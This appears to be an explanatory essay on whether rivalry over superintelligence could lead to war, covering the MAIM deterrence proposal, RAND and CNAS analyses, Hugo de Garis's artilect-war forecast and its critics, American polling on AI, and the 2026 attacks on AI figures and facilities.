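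In bargaining terms, MAIM would keep the peace by preventing the shift in power. A could ruin B's training run by hacking it, so A would not have to choose between nuclear war and being at B's mercy. B would know this and would not start the run. Hendrycks and colleagues see no need for a long treaty negotiation first, but they do want governments to maintain the standoff. They propose that rivals tell each other which actions would provoke which responses, build large data centres far from cities, and allow inspections so that nobody bombs a data centre that only runs chatbots. AI systems could perhaps carry out these inspections without revealing a site's secrets. Hendrycks and colleagues don't expect the standoff to last for decades.

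Hendrycks and colleagues recommend covert attacks partly because training runs are unpredictable, which makes sabotage hard to tell from bad luck. That lowers the risk of retaliation but undermines the plan's aim of deterrence, because a government that blames its engineers for a failed run learns nothing about its rival's resolve and will try again. Sabotage can deter that government only if it is detected, which makes retaliation more likely. RAND analysts have also criticised the plan.

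MAIM also differs from nuclear deterrence in that the threatened response is a preventive attack rather than retaliation for an earlier one. If deterrence failed because one government doubted the threat, or thought it could finish its project before anyone reacted, its rival would have to carry out the threat or accept defeat. By then the slower methods might not work in time, leaving only missiles. Hendrycks and colleagues seem aware of this, since they give "extreme escalation" as the typical outcome of an American "Manhattan Project" for superintelligence.

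### The race itself as a danger

Other writers think the race itself makes war more likely. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman. *The Manhattan Trap* argues that the case for racing undermines itself. Supporters of racing assume that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive advantage over even the strongest armies. But a rival who believes the same thing has a strong reason to attack before the race is over. The rival might hold back if it thought it could still win, but then the race would be close, and the country that started it could not count on victory. Anyone who doubts that superintelligence would be so powerful has less reason to fear an attack, but also less reason to race.

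Katzke and Futerman similarly take no position on how likely humans are to lose control of a superintelligence. They point out that a machine able to defeat a superpower's armed forces could also defeat those of the state that built it. The same rapid progress that would produce such a machine would leave its builders the least time to make it safe.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the opposite case in June 2024, arguing that the United States should compete fiercely to stay ahead. A healthy lead, he wrote, would let it slow down at the critical moment to work on safety, and then negotiate an international agreement from a position of strength. Rendall and colleagues object that the plan works only if China doesn't start a preventive war before the United States gets there. Even then, Washington would have to frighten Beijing into accepting its terms, or disarm it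 without intolerable losses. A larger lead might deter some attacks, but by Fearon's reasoning it would also frighten the other side. The physicist Anthony Aguirre draws the stricter conclusion that people should not build superhuman general-purpose AI at all.

Rendall and colleagues expect a race to raise the risk of war even if no government plans a preventive attack. Military AI would shorten the time for decisions in a crisis, and a weaker state that was losing ground might let machines decide when to launch its nuclear weapons. There is a precedent in the Soviet "dead hand" system, which was designed to retaliate after the country's leaders had been killed. AI is also harder to count than planes or missiles, so two governments could study the same facts and both conclude that they would win. Secret cyberattacks could make this worse, because a state might enter a confrontation unaware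 that its rival had already broken into its systems. These dangers belong to the part of Fearon's theory about hidden strength, and they would exist even if neither side came close to superintelligence.

In the same paper, Rendall and colleagues are less sure that a state would deliberately start a preventive war. Policymakers have never dealt with a superintelligence and may dismiss the idea as science fiction, in which case they would not start a war over it. They might also be unable to destroy a rival's programme. From the outside, training an AI model looks like a large building using a lot of electricity. Since both leading countries have nuclear weapons, Rendall and colleagues find it "hard to imagine" either of them going to war over an activity that looks harmless.

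They then weaken each of these doubts. The United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and they think a government might do so again to keep a rival from gaining a decisive strategic advantage, especially if the rival's best systems were clearly improving themselves very quickly. The disbelief that now protects the peace could therefore vanish quickly, just when leaders had the least time to think or to check what they had been told.

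An AI race could also start a war over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips and which China claims as its own territory. Rendall and colleagues argue that a race would add to the existing tension and make a crisis in the Taiwan Strait more likely to turn into war. This could happen even if no government believed in superintelligence strongly enough to bomb a data centre, because a government would only have to care somewhat more than it does today about who controls the chip factories. The result would still be a war between great powers, but AI would be one of several causes.

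How much of this applies now depends on whether two countries are racing. Rendall and colleagues think China is not obviously trying to reach superintelligence first, at least in public, and they cite research which found that US-associated actors had promoted almost all of the talk of such a race. Even the US government has not consistently treated China as an opponent in a race for world domination. It has repeatedly loosened its export controls and allowed Nvidia to ship its H200 chips to China under certain conditions. Rendall and colleagues worry that American talk of a race could persuade China to join one.

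### *Superpowers and AGI* and its headlines

The argument reached a wider public in September 2026, after the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a study of AGI and US rivalry with China. Jacob Stokes, its author, worked on national security in the Obama administration. He assumes, rather than predicts, that AGI is imminent or already exists, and examines how the United States and China would then behave.

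Stokes ends with nine recommendations. The controversial one is to run a scenario exercise on "when and how the United States might intervene" to keep China from building AGI. In such an exercise, officials rehearse their decisions in an imagined crisis. He does not recommend an attack in any of the nine. He also recommends preparing to reverse engineer or steal AGI technology if China gets it first, and opening diplomatic channels on AI with allies and with China, whose leader had discussed the subject with President Trump that May.

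He does discuss strikes in the body of the study, as one of several measures whose feasibility the government should consider. They include an attack before China had finished its system. TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* quotes him as calling missiles and bombs "the most dangerous" option, with "the most escalation risk". Wilkins's *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (2026) quotes him as writing that cyberattacks "might not provoke large-scale retaliation". Hendrycks and colleagues describe a similar order of escalation.

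At an online event in early September, Stokes was more specific than the written recommendation. He said that agencies including the Department of Defense and the National Security Agency should start working out what intelligence they would need to justify extreme measures, including espionage and military strikes. He was calling for them to prepare for a decision, not to bomb China.

Press coverage blurred these differences. Wilkins wrote that a state lagging behind "could" try to sabotage the leader's systems. TechRadar introduced the same quotation by saying that the United States "should" do so, under a headline that began with "Bomb". An AI-generated entry in a database of AI incidents, OECD's *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026), described the study as a proposal for strikes. A reader who saw only this coverage would think that a former White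 House official had recommended a war.

Stokes's own analysis gives less reason for an attack than the headlines suggest. CNAS states that building AGI would not automatically bring either country geopolitical dominance, because a government would still have to turn the technology into wealth and military power, and might sometimes fail. Under the bargaining theory, a slower and less certain shift in power weakens the case for attacking. Stokes also thinks AGI might arrive gradually, with no visible moment of success. A government waiting for a clear signal to strike might never get one, or might act on a false alarm. He still expects the push for AGI to increase the risk of military conflict.

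*Military strikes on China's data centers?*, a commentary in China's state-run Global Times, called talk of using force against civilian infrastructure "indistinguishable from terrorism". It presented Stokes's remark at the event that policymakers should "work backwards from the science to the policy implications" as an admission that he had wanted to influence policy from the start. Stokes had been comparing AI with nuclear weapons, whose science officials had to learn before they could make sensible policy. The commentary also warned that his ideas might become official policy, since CNAS has long advised the US government.

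That response also matters for MAIM, because Hendrycks and colleagues want each side's readiness to sabotage the other to be common knowledge, so that neither misreads an attack when it comes. A Chinese state newspaper wrote of "fantasies of force" in response to a proposal only to rehearse the decision. If Chinese officials reached the same conclusion, they might abandon a dangerous project, as MAIM predicts, or they might hide it better and try to finish sooner.

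## The sceptics' case: the dispute stays political, or the fighting stays small

Sceptics dispute different steps in the predicted path to war. De Garis's critics mostly doubt that two armed camps would ever form. Specialists in international relations doubt that a government would attack a nuclear-armed rival over AI. Some writers think other dangers from AI are more pressing.

### Kurzweil's answer: people will merge with the machines

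The American inventor Ray Kurzweil expects people to merge with machines gradually, so the Terrans would have no separate race of artilects to fight. Anyone who still resisted would be hopelessly outmatched. He thinks the merger could go far beyond implants, writing that in a virtual environment "a virtual body will do just fine", as quoted by the religion scholar Robert Geraci (2010) in *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI*.

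Notaro (2014) makes the argument with more everyday examples in *Transhumanism*. People already use caffeine and antidepressants to change how their minds work, and most of them may come to see a wireless link between brain and computer as equally normal. Notaro concludes that enhancement is inevitable but a gigadeath war is not. De Garis's prediction might still lead extremists who take it seriously to rebel against new technology.

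De Garis calls Kurzweil "over-optimistic" in *The Coming Artilect War* (2012), and the two men argued about it in a BBC programme, *Human V2.0*. De Garis replies that Cyborgs would alarm the Terrans and bring the war closer. He also gives the Terrans a family motive in the 2008 paper, where he expects parents to be horrified at the thought of their own children becoming artilects and "utterly alien to them".

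Kurzweil's own view of progress also makes the merger less gradual than it sounds. Geraci and Robinson (2019), in *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism*, summarise it as exponential growth in computer hardware, leading to human-level AI and, soon afterwards, to far greater intelligence that people can match only by merging with machines. If an implant added 1% to a brain's capacity and its successors doubled in power every year, the machine part would overtake the brain in seven years and exceed it a thousandfold in 17. People usually have longer than that to get used to a new technology.

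Kurzweil may well be right that resisters would be outmatched once enhanced people and their machines exist. But de Garis's Terrans would strike before then, and the prospect of being outmatched later would give them a reason to do so.

His case would be much stronger if useful and reversible implants became common before anyone built superintelligence, because there would then be no clear border between the two camps. So far, AI has advanced quickly, while only small numbers of patients have received brain-computer implants. Merging may still blur that border one day, but it can't prevent a dispute that starts first.

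### Geraci's reading: an apocalypse with machines

The AI researcher Chris Malcolm dismissed de Garis's scenario as "entertaining science fiction horror stories". Geraci takes it more seriously and traces it to Jewish and Christian apocalypses such as the Book of Revelation. In these stories, God has a plan and is about to defeat the evil that makes good people suffer. The faithful will then live for ever in a new kingdom, in glorified bodies. Geraci finds the same structure in a group of popular science books that he calls "Apocalyptic AI". Moravec and Kurzweil wrote the main ones, and Geraci lists de Garis's 2005 book, *The Artilect War*, among those that support them.

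Geraci and Robinson break the pattern into four beliefs. The first is that mind and body are separate, and the mind is the valuable part. The second is that humans suffer because their brains learn slowly and their bodies die. The third is that a glorious world of computation will end this suffering, and the fourth is that people will enter that world by copying their minds into machines.

Much of *The Artilect War* fits the apocalyptic pattern. Geraci cites its complaint that creatures made of protein will never think as well as immortal machines, its suggestion that the laws of physics may make such machines inevitable, and its view that their arrival would be morally good. But the ending is different, because the faithful in an apocalypse are promised salvation, whereas de Garis's Cosmists may be killed by the godlike machines they build. De Garis also sympathises with both sides of the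 war, which is unusual for an apocalyptic prophet.

Even a perfect fit would not show the prediction is wrong. Philosophers call the mistake of judging a belief by its origin the genetic fallacy. Johannes Kepler looked for the laws of planetary motion partly because he believed God had arranged the heavens in harmony, and his laws describe the orbits well whatever his motives. Likewise, whether Terrans would attack Cosmists depends on their fears, weapons and other options.

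The origin does affect how much de Garis's own certainty should count. In probability terms, a prediction is evidence for a war only to the extent that

P(he predicts it, if a war is coming) ÷ P(he predicts it, if no war is coming)

is greater than 1. If religious habits of thought would have led him to predict a final battle either way, the ratio is 1 and his conviction tells us nothing. His arguments would remain, and a reader would have to judge them without relying on his authority. Geraci doesn't try to settle whether the predictions are plausible. His concern is that such books shape public debate and the funding of research even if they are wrong.

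Geraci's reading also gives de Garis some support, since it suggests that people may hold beliefs about AI as firmly as religious ones. Such beliefs need not lead to violence. Geraci and Robinson describe the Panacea Society, an English group founded in 1919, whose seventy or so members waited for Jesus to return to Bedford, which they believed had been the site of the Garden of Eden. They campaigned for the bishops to open a sealed box of prophecies and posted squares of linen to thousands of people as a cure for illness. The last member died in 2012. Unlike the Cosmists in de Garis's scenario, however, they had no enemies who threatened to prevent the new world they hoped for.

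Geraci's comparison with Japan is a harder problem for de Garis, who expects a visceral fear of difference to help drive the Terrans. When Japanese factories installed their first robots, Shinto priests sometimes held ceremonies for the machines and workers brought them flowers. The roboticist Masahiro Mori wrote that robots have the Buddha-nature, the potential for enlightenment. Geraci thinks these traditions help explain why people in Japan have welcomed robots into public life. If the fear depends this much on culture, a worldwide Terran movement is much less likely. But a fear that is stronger in some countries than in others could still be dangerous, because it might turn the dispute into a quarrel between states.

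### Why a preventive war looks unlikely

In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, written for RAND, Burdette and Demelash (2025) assume rapid progress towards AGI and ask how it would affect international politics. They identify variables that shape the pressure on a government to attack before a rival grows stronger, then apply this framework to three scenarios in which the pressure might lead to war. They conclude that the probability of war is low in absolute terms, and that a state would be more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from getting one.

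The second finding may seem odd, since the state that is behind has more to fear. The bargaining theory described earlier suggests a possible explanation. Before anyone has AGI, a government can't be sure that AGI will work or matter, so going to war would mean accepting certain losses to avoid an uncertain one. A government that already has AGI knows what AGI can do, and may also suffer smaller losses in a war. The table illustrates this with invented numbers, out of 100 points in dispute, and assumes that the attack stops the rival.

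| | Attacker has no AGI | Attacker has AGI, and war is cheap | Attacker has AGI, but the rival can retaliate with nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker's points if it stops the rival, before costs | 60 | 80 | 80 |
| Cost of the war to the attacker | 10 | 5 | 45 |
| Chance that the rival gets a powerful AGI if left alone | 20% | 90% | 90% |
| Attacker's points if the rival does | 20 | 60 | 60 |
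| Attacker's points if the rival doesn't | 60 | 80 | 80 |
| Value of attacking | 50 | 75 | 35 |
| Value of waiting | 52 | 62 | 62 |
| Better choice | Wait | Attack | Wait |

The last column matters most for the United States and China. A state with a monopoly on AGI would be tempted to attack only if it thought its rival would not retaliate with nuclear weapons. The result in the first column is also sensitive to the estimated chance of a powerful rival AGI. If the potential attacker put that chance at 30% instead of 20%, waiting would be worth 48 points and it would attack.

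The risk of war therefore depends heavily on what leaders believe. The newsletter Import AI answered the study's question, whether the race makes war more likely, with "Yes, if people believe in powerful AI". It described a dilemma for people who advise governments. Leaders need to understand what AI may soon be able to do, but the better they understand it, the more reason some of them may have to attack. Keeping them ignorant would hardly be safer, since they might then learn the truth suddenly, in the middle of a crisis.

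The finding also gives no figure for "low". If it meant a 1% chance of a war that killed a billion people, the expected toll would still be 10 million. The finding counts against de Garis's confidence that a great war is likely, but it gives no reason to ignore the risk.

### Fearon on nuclear weapons

In his chapter for RAND, Fearon explains why he expects the nuclear column of such a table to stay as it is. He objects to arguments that give AGI any power the laws of physics allow. If AGI could control generals' minds, no defence would help, but then nuclear weapons would not be the main worry either. He asks instead what even a superintelligence could not do. For example, it could not predict which way an army would move if the general decided by tossing a coin in private. Nor could it calculate how a complicated war would turn out, because nobody could give it enough information.

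To disarm a nuclear power, an attacker would have to destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and buried stores at almost the same moment. Thousands of steps would have to succeed, and nobody could rehearse the whole attack. If the victim has 200 weapons and the attacker has an independent 99% chance of destroying each one, the chance of destroying them all is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%. On average, two would survive to hit the attacker's cities.

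They might not be independent. One successful cyberattack on the victim's communications could disable every weapon at once, which is why AI worries people more than better missiles do. Fearon answers that governments can isolate these systems more strictly from outside networks and send orders using printed code tables. He also thinks the damage would be temporary unless the attacker quickly followed the cyberattack with bombs or overthrew the government.

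A country that feared it could not rely on its missiles could deliver its bombs in other ways. It could smuggle small devices into the attacker's cities, as criminals smuggle drugs, or hide them on the seabed. Russia has developed Poseidon, a long-range nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because it worried about American missile defences. If AI made submarines easy to find in the oceans, they could move to Lake Superior or Lake Baikal, where enemy ships can't hunt them.

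Fearon argues that even if AGI made a country much richer and its conventional forces much stronger, conquering a nuclear power would not be safe. Before nuclear weapons, a country's safety depended on the size of its army and economy. North Korea has about 7% of the American population and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make an invasion very unlikely. Even on an ordinary battlefield, he guesses that AGI would help defenders more than attackers, who have to cross open ground under better-aimed fire. If both sides could hack each other, neither could be sure its own systems would work, which might also make them slower to attack.

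Fearon notes several limits to this reassurance. AGI could weaken a country's deterrent for a while before that country found countermeasures, and the resulting arms race would carry its own dangers. He thinks a planned first strike is unlikely, but worries more about a crisis in which each government fears the other is about to strike. Better targeting might also help China disable American forces at the start of an attack on Taiwan.

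He compares war between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war and the side that cares more can win despite having a weaker army. How much leaders care about AGI therefore matters. If both governments believed that losing the race meant losing their independence, both would bid very high. The weapons that would survive an attack, and so help deter one, would still be there if deterrence failed. If Fearon is right, the third link in the chain is less probable, but a war that happened anyway would kill just as many people.

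### What the critics of MAIM object to

Fearon's reasoning doesn't rule out smaller attacks that don't try to disarm anyone, the kind that Mutual Assured AI Malfunction relies on. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr criticised that plan in a 2025 RAND commentary, *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, and Mazarr restates their objections in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*.

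Some sceptics argue that MAIM's threat of sabotage isn't credible, because an AI industry may have hundreds of important targets, and neither the United States nor China could hit so many in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Supporters can reply that a saboteur only needs to spoil the leading project, and that hacking a few sites may be enough. Such sabotage works best while a few companies at known addresses do the most advanced work, and less well once a government expects it and spreads its computers out.

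Like Stokes, Mazarr doubts there would be a clear signal to attack, because he expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps. A government that attacked early would be starting a war over something that might never have mattered. If it waited for certainty, its rival's AI might already be able to block the attack, so the threat would fail when it was most needed.

Mazarr and his colleagues also doubt that intelligence about a rival's progress would ever be reliable enough to justify a war. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) likewise argues that reliable observation is harder than Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge in their MAIM proposal. Spies can count buildings and measure electricity use, but a better training method may leave no trace outside the laboratory. Hendrycks and colleagues do propose inspections, but these would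 help only if governments accepted them before a crisis.

Not all of these objections make war less likely. If neither side can carry out a useful attack, a sensible government will not try. But Mazarr and his colleagues also think governments that adopted MAIM anyway would watch each other "with an intensity verging on paranoia", and that the result could be a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Their criticism is a good reason to expect MAIM to fail to keep the peace, so it is reassuring about war only if governments do not adopt the plan.

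### Alternatives that make an attack pointless

Mazarr thinks MAIM rests on a misunderstanding of why the superpowers didn't go to war with each other during the Cold War. Each could still retaliate after a first strike, so neither could gain by striking first. He wants the same for AI. Under his plan, "Resilient Equilibrium", the United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. The United States would also collect better intelligence on foreign AI and keep investing so that it never fell far behind. Above all, it would disperse and harden its data centres and prepare society for cyberattacks, engineered diseases and AI systems that escape control.

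The promise is the weakest part because nobody can enforce it once one side is much stronger, a problem Fearon described in 1995. Mazarr admits that promises alone would not remove the fear, so he centres his plan on resilience. But a country that hides its data centres to make them more resilient also makes it harder for a rival to see that they are harmless.

Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, propose something similar. They think an all-out race is dangerous because each side expects the winner to gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. Their strategy is for the United States to ride out a rival's breakthrough, rather than to win the race or slow it, by making its AI industry harder to cripple and developing ways to counter new AI-enabled weapons. In the table above, this would raise the value of waiting,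 because a side would lose fewer points if its rival built AGI.

These plans work best if AI advances unevenly and gives everyone time to adapt, as Mazarr expects. He adds that neither government now seems to fear sudden defeat, and that most reports describe Chinese experts as seeing a gradual competition in which the spread of AI through the economy matters as much as the best model. He concedes that a single dramatic threshold could change their minds.

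Sceptics also disagree about whether a slow transition is safe. In another chapter of the RAND collection, the political scientist Sarah Kreps argues that a long period of uncertainty before AGI is the main danger, because each government can misjudge what the other has. She thinks a faster and more open race might be more stable. Miles Brundage, in the same collection, sees speed as the danger because competitors cut corners on safety. If Kreps is right, the gradual progress that reassures Mazarr would give governments more years to misjudge each other.

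### Dangers that may come sooner

Other dangers from AI may be more pressing than a war over superintelligence. Fearon worries less about a war between great powers than about AI that helps a terrorist make a contagious disease. Among 8 billion people, he writes, more than one would try. Such an attack might kill a great many people, but it would not be a war over superintelligence.

A mistake by a military AI system could also start an ordinary war. Suppose an AI-written intelligence report wrongly described a Chinese cargo ship as carrying missiles, and officers acted on it before anyone checked it against other evidence. They might turn a warship toward the cargo ship, and the Chinese side would not know why it was approaching.

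AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) argues that researchers and policymakers focus too much on the idea of AI launching nuclear weapons and neglect more realistic threats. A war that began with a mistaken report could be as deadly as one that began with a raid on a data centre. Governments can reduce the risk now by requiring people to check what AI systems write.

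But the more distant danger remains alongside the nearer one, because the same weakness affects both. A government that wanted to know whether a rival was close to superintelligence would probably use AI to sort through satellite images, intercepted messages and power records. If it already feared losing the race, it would be more inclined to believe a false alarm and would have less time to check it.

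## Does the public dispute over AI divide people evenly, and does it turn violent?

De Garis expected two hostile camps of similar size partly because of votes he held at his own talks. He usually ended by asking people whether humanity should build artilects, despite the risk that they might one day decide to wipe humanity out. In his 2008 paper, he reports that his audiences tended to divide about equally, with 40% to 60% in favour. He thought such an even split would make the war "all the more divisive and bitter".

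### Why a lecture audience is a poor sample

People who attend a lecture on artilects, or godlike machines, are not typical of the public. Suppose only 20 in every 100 people would vote to build artilects, but those 20 are four times as likely as the other 80 to attend. The audience would then contain equal numbers from each group (20 × 4 = 80 × 1), and its vote would split 50/50. Polling more audiences would not correct the error, because each would be skewed in the same way.

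The voters had also just heard de Garis's version of the arguments, and they could answer only yes or no. He noticed that most of them were "highly ambivalent", as he is himself. People who are each torn between awe and fear can produce the same vote count as two hostile camps, but ambivalent people are unlikely to kill one another over the answer.

### What the polls found

Professional pollsters try to avoid this problem by choosing people at random, or by weighting answers so that the sample resembles the population. Several asked Americans about AI in the autumn of 2026. The question closest to de Garis's came from Data for Progress, a polling firm on the American left. The firm asked more than 1,300 likely voters about a bill that would pause advanced AI development until a new regulator had set safety rules, and would ban superintelligence permanently. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters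 Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* reports that 68% supported the bill and 25% opposed it.

Because the question joined two proposals, the answers don't show how many people would support the ban without the pause. A differently worded YouGov survey of 2,051 American adults, conducted on 16–18 September for CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, found that people wanted to slow AI down but very few wanted to stop it completely. Both results could be right, since a person can want to keep chatbots and still oppose machines that outthink people and resist being shut down.

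Two October polls covered broader questions. The AP-NORC Center asked about the speed of AI's development, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). Ipsos, polling for ABC News and the Washington Post, asked whether AI was good or bad for society, according to The Pulse of NH's summary, *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*.

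| Question | More cautious answer | Less cautious answer |
|---|---|---|
| Should humanity build artilects despite the risk of extinction? (de Garis's audiences) | 40–60% no | 40–60% yes |
| Should the US pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence? (Data for Progress) | 68% support | 25% oppose |
| How fast is AI developing? (AP-NORC) | 64% too fast | 27% about right, 8% too slow |
| Is AI good or bad for society? (Ipsos) | 57% bad | 42% good |

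On superintelligence, the cautious side outnumbers the other by nearly three to one. This fits de Garis's separate guess, that most people would become Terrans, much better than it fits his votes. But all the respondents were American, so the figures can't show whether people in China or Europe agree.

Fear of extinction is common, but it isn't most people's main worry. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 73% of Americans were concerned about a potential threat to human survival. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at the university, noted that Americans were much more worried about people using AI to harm others. In an Ipsos poll, 33% saw a high risk of human extinction, compared with 73% who saw a high risk that secure computers would be hacked and 65% that many jobs would be lost. A government can do something for people who fear for their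 jobs or data without deciding whether anyone should build superintelligence, so many of the worried majority could accept a compromise that a strict Terran would reject.

The disagreement also cuts across the political parties. The bill was supported by 72% of Democrats and 63% of Republicans, and few people in the AP-NORC poll thought either party had an advantage in handling AI. A quarrel is easier to contain when people on each side share a party, a church or a family with people on the other. But the dispute may become more partisan. About three-quarters of Democrats thought AI was developing too fast, compared with only about half of Republicans, and President Trump has opposed slowing it down. If attitudes to AI became a matter of party loyalty, the split would become more even and more bitter, though the hostility would come largely from the existing quarrel between the parties.

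### How many people are Cosmists?

None of these figures measures support for the true Cosmist view, that humans should build godlike machines even at the cost of their own extinction, but they do suggest an upper limit. A Cosmist could hardly support a permanent ban on superintelligence, so nearly all American Cosmists should be among the 25% who opposed the bill or the 7% who took neither side.

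The real number of Cosmists is probably far smaller. People can oppose a ban because they distrust regulation, doubt that superintelligence is possible, or want their country to stay ahead of China. AP-NORC found Republicans more likely than Democrats to stress economic growth and competition with other countries. Anyone who wanted prosperity and security for humans would want to stop a machine that seemed likely to kill everybody, whereas de Garis's Cosmists would keep building it.

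A few prominent people come closer to Cosmism. The computer scientist Richard Sutton, a pioneer of machines that learn by trial and error, argued in a 2023 talk that people should prepare for AI to succeed them rather than resist it. But many people building advanced AI regard human extinction as a disaster to prevent. Evan Hubinger puts the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%, and he works on alignment at Anthropic to reduce it. Leaders of the companies developing the most advanced AI have called for a slowdown so that regulation can catch up, whereas de Garis expected such people to refuse any limit.

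His prediction that alarmed researchers would resign has begun to come true. In September 2026, Jacob Coxon left Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". But several researchers who publicly shared Coxon's concern were still working at leading companies.

Terrans are as hard to count as Cosmists. The poll found that 68% supported the bill, but it did not measure whether they would fight for it.

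### The attacks of 2026

A very small number of people have used violence. Early on 6 April 2026, someone fired 13 shots at the front door of Indianapolis city councillor Ron Gibson while he and his eight-year-old son were at home. Neither was hurt. According to CBS News' *Indianapolis city councilor says his home was shot at 13 times*, the attacker left a note reading "NO DATA CENTERS".

Gibson had backed a plan for a data centre in his district, and a city commission had approved the rezoning five days before the shooting. In *Shots fired at home of Indiana politician*, Wu describes months of protest in the historically Black neighbourhood chosen for the site, where industry had already caused pollution. Police called the shooting targeted and the FBI joined the investigation, but in late October there was still no record of an arrest.

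On 10 April, a firebomb set fire to a gate at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. Security staff put out the fire, and nobody was hurt. Prosecutors accuse Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, of throwing the firebomb and then threatening to burn down OpenAI's headquarters. Associated Press' *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home pleads not guilty* (2026) reports that he pleaded not guilty in May to state charges that include attempted murder. It also quotes court filings that say he wrote warnings of "impending extinction".

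Moreno-Gama's lawyer blames a mental health crisis and had already called the case a property crime at best. An FBI official called the attack planned and targeted, according to El Nuevo Día's *Acusado de atacar la casa del CEO de OpenAI* (2026). A judge granted the defence's request for a mental health evaluation. According to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026), the court set a date in July for the preliminary hearing, at which a judge decides whether there is enough evidence for a trial. By late October Moreno-Gama had also pleaded not guilty to federal charges. No verdict has established what he did or intended.

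The third attack was on property. In mid-September, about ten people smashed windows and sprayed graffiti at Mila, the AI institute in Montreal that Yoshua Bengio founded. Wilkins (2026), in *Protestors Ransack AI Lab*, reports that one slogan was "burn the data centers" and that vandals also damaged a nearby AI company's building. Police questioned a 25-year-old woman and released her without conditions. Bengio is one of the best-known scientists warning about AI, so his institute is an odd target for anyone who shares his concerns.

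These events partly resemble the assassinations and sabotage that de Garis forecast in his 2008 paper as a late stage before war. One of the 2026 attacks was on the home of an AI company's head, but none of them killed anyone. The Indianapolis attacker targeted a local politician, apparently because of a building. Technology companies have hired more bodyguards, but these are very different from the armed Cosmists in de Garis's scenario.

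A forecast that some people will attack a feared technology is also fairly safe. Theodore Kaczynski, the American terrorist known as the Unabomber, had killed three people and injured 23 in a campaign against modern technology that ended in 1996, years before de Garis's paper. To use invented numbers, suppose a reader gave de Garis's war a 5% chance before 2026, and thought scattered attacks had a 95% chance of happening if the war was coming and an 80% chance if it wasn't. After the attacks, the reader's estimate should be

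(0.05 × 0.95) ÷ (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.95 × 0.80) ≈ 5.9%

Such attacks barely change the estimate because they would probably happen even if no war were coming. Evidence of armed groups recruiting and fighting would change it much more, since that would be rare without a coming war.

### A movement or a series of attacks?

Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, places the April attacks in a longer history in *War Against Technology* (2026). He finds this extremism among anarchists, ecological extremists and parts of the far right. Its followers tend to see technology as one connected system that threatens people's livelihoods, identity and ultimately survival. Some attack a researcher or executive to inspire imitators, while others damage power lines, data centres or railways to try to weaken the whole system.

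The second kind is more developed in Europe than in North America. The Vulkangruppe, a German anarchist network, has carried out at least 13 attacks since 2011. In January 2026 it claimed an attack that cut off electricity to 45,000 homes in Berlin, partly as a protest against AI's demand for power. Anarchists also set fire to the construction site of an AI campus near Paris in November 2025. These attacks are deliberate and repeated, so they come closer to organised violence than the three in North America, but they mostly damage property and seldom cause casualties.

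Lubrano thinks separate people and cells are converging on similar targets without a coordinated campaign. He told AFP that "lone wolves" is a misleading name for attackers who share an online world. In *A Silent Escalation* (2026), he describes the Altman attack as one more step in a quiet escalation and expects further attacks on both people and infrastructure. His evidence for an upward trend is weaker than his account of the pattern. He acknowledges that nobody has built a comprehensive database of anti-technology attacks, and without one it is hard to tell a real increase from better reporting.

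McCabe (2026), in *Will AI Concerns Become a New Source of Terrorism?*, a study for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), is more cautious. According to Exame's *O sentimento anti-IA pode se tornar uma nova fonte de terrorismo?* (2026), the study classes both April attacks as terrorism but found no link between the attackers, no organisation directing them, and no sign of independent attackers inspiring one another. It did find wider vandalism. By early September, people in the United States had destroyed more than 240 of Flock Safety's number-plate cameras, which use AI. Many of them may have no opinion about superintelligence, so this figure is little help in estimating the size of a Terran movement.

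### Does talk of extinction radicalise people?

After the attack on Altman's home, critics blamed people who warn that AI may exterminate humanity. The Straits Times' *Anxiety, resentment around AI spur violence against tech's figureheads* quotes Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who writes the newsletter AI Panic, as saying that their rhetoric "radicalizes the most vulnerable individuals". Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, called the language of groups that want to pause or stop AI "out of control".

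The groups rejected violence. Valerie Sizemore, a co-founder of Stop AI, said "Violence will not help" and urged people to take non-violent action. She said Moreno-Gama had earlier asked on the group's online forum whether he could discuss violence against the founders of AI companies. The moderators told him that he would be banned for it, and he never returned. A group can enforce a rule against violence, but a person can easily leave and carry on alone.

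Other experts blame the industry's supporters. Combs (2026), in *'AI evangelism' is contributing to anti-tech extremism, experts say*, reports their concern that describing AI as inevitable and disruptive makes people desperate. Altman suspected that a critical profile of him in The New Yorker that week also contributed to the attack on his house. He also wrote that "the fear and anxiety about AI is justified", according to SFist's *20-Year-Old Texas Man Accused of Firebombing Sam Altman's House* (2026).

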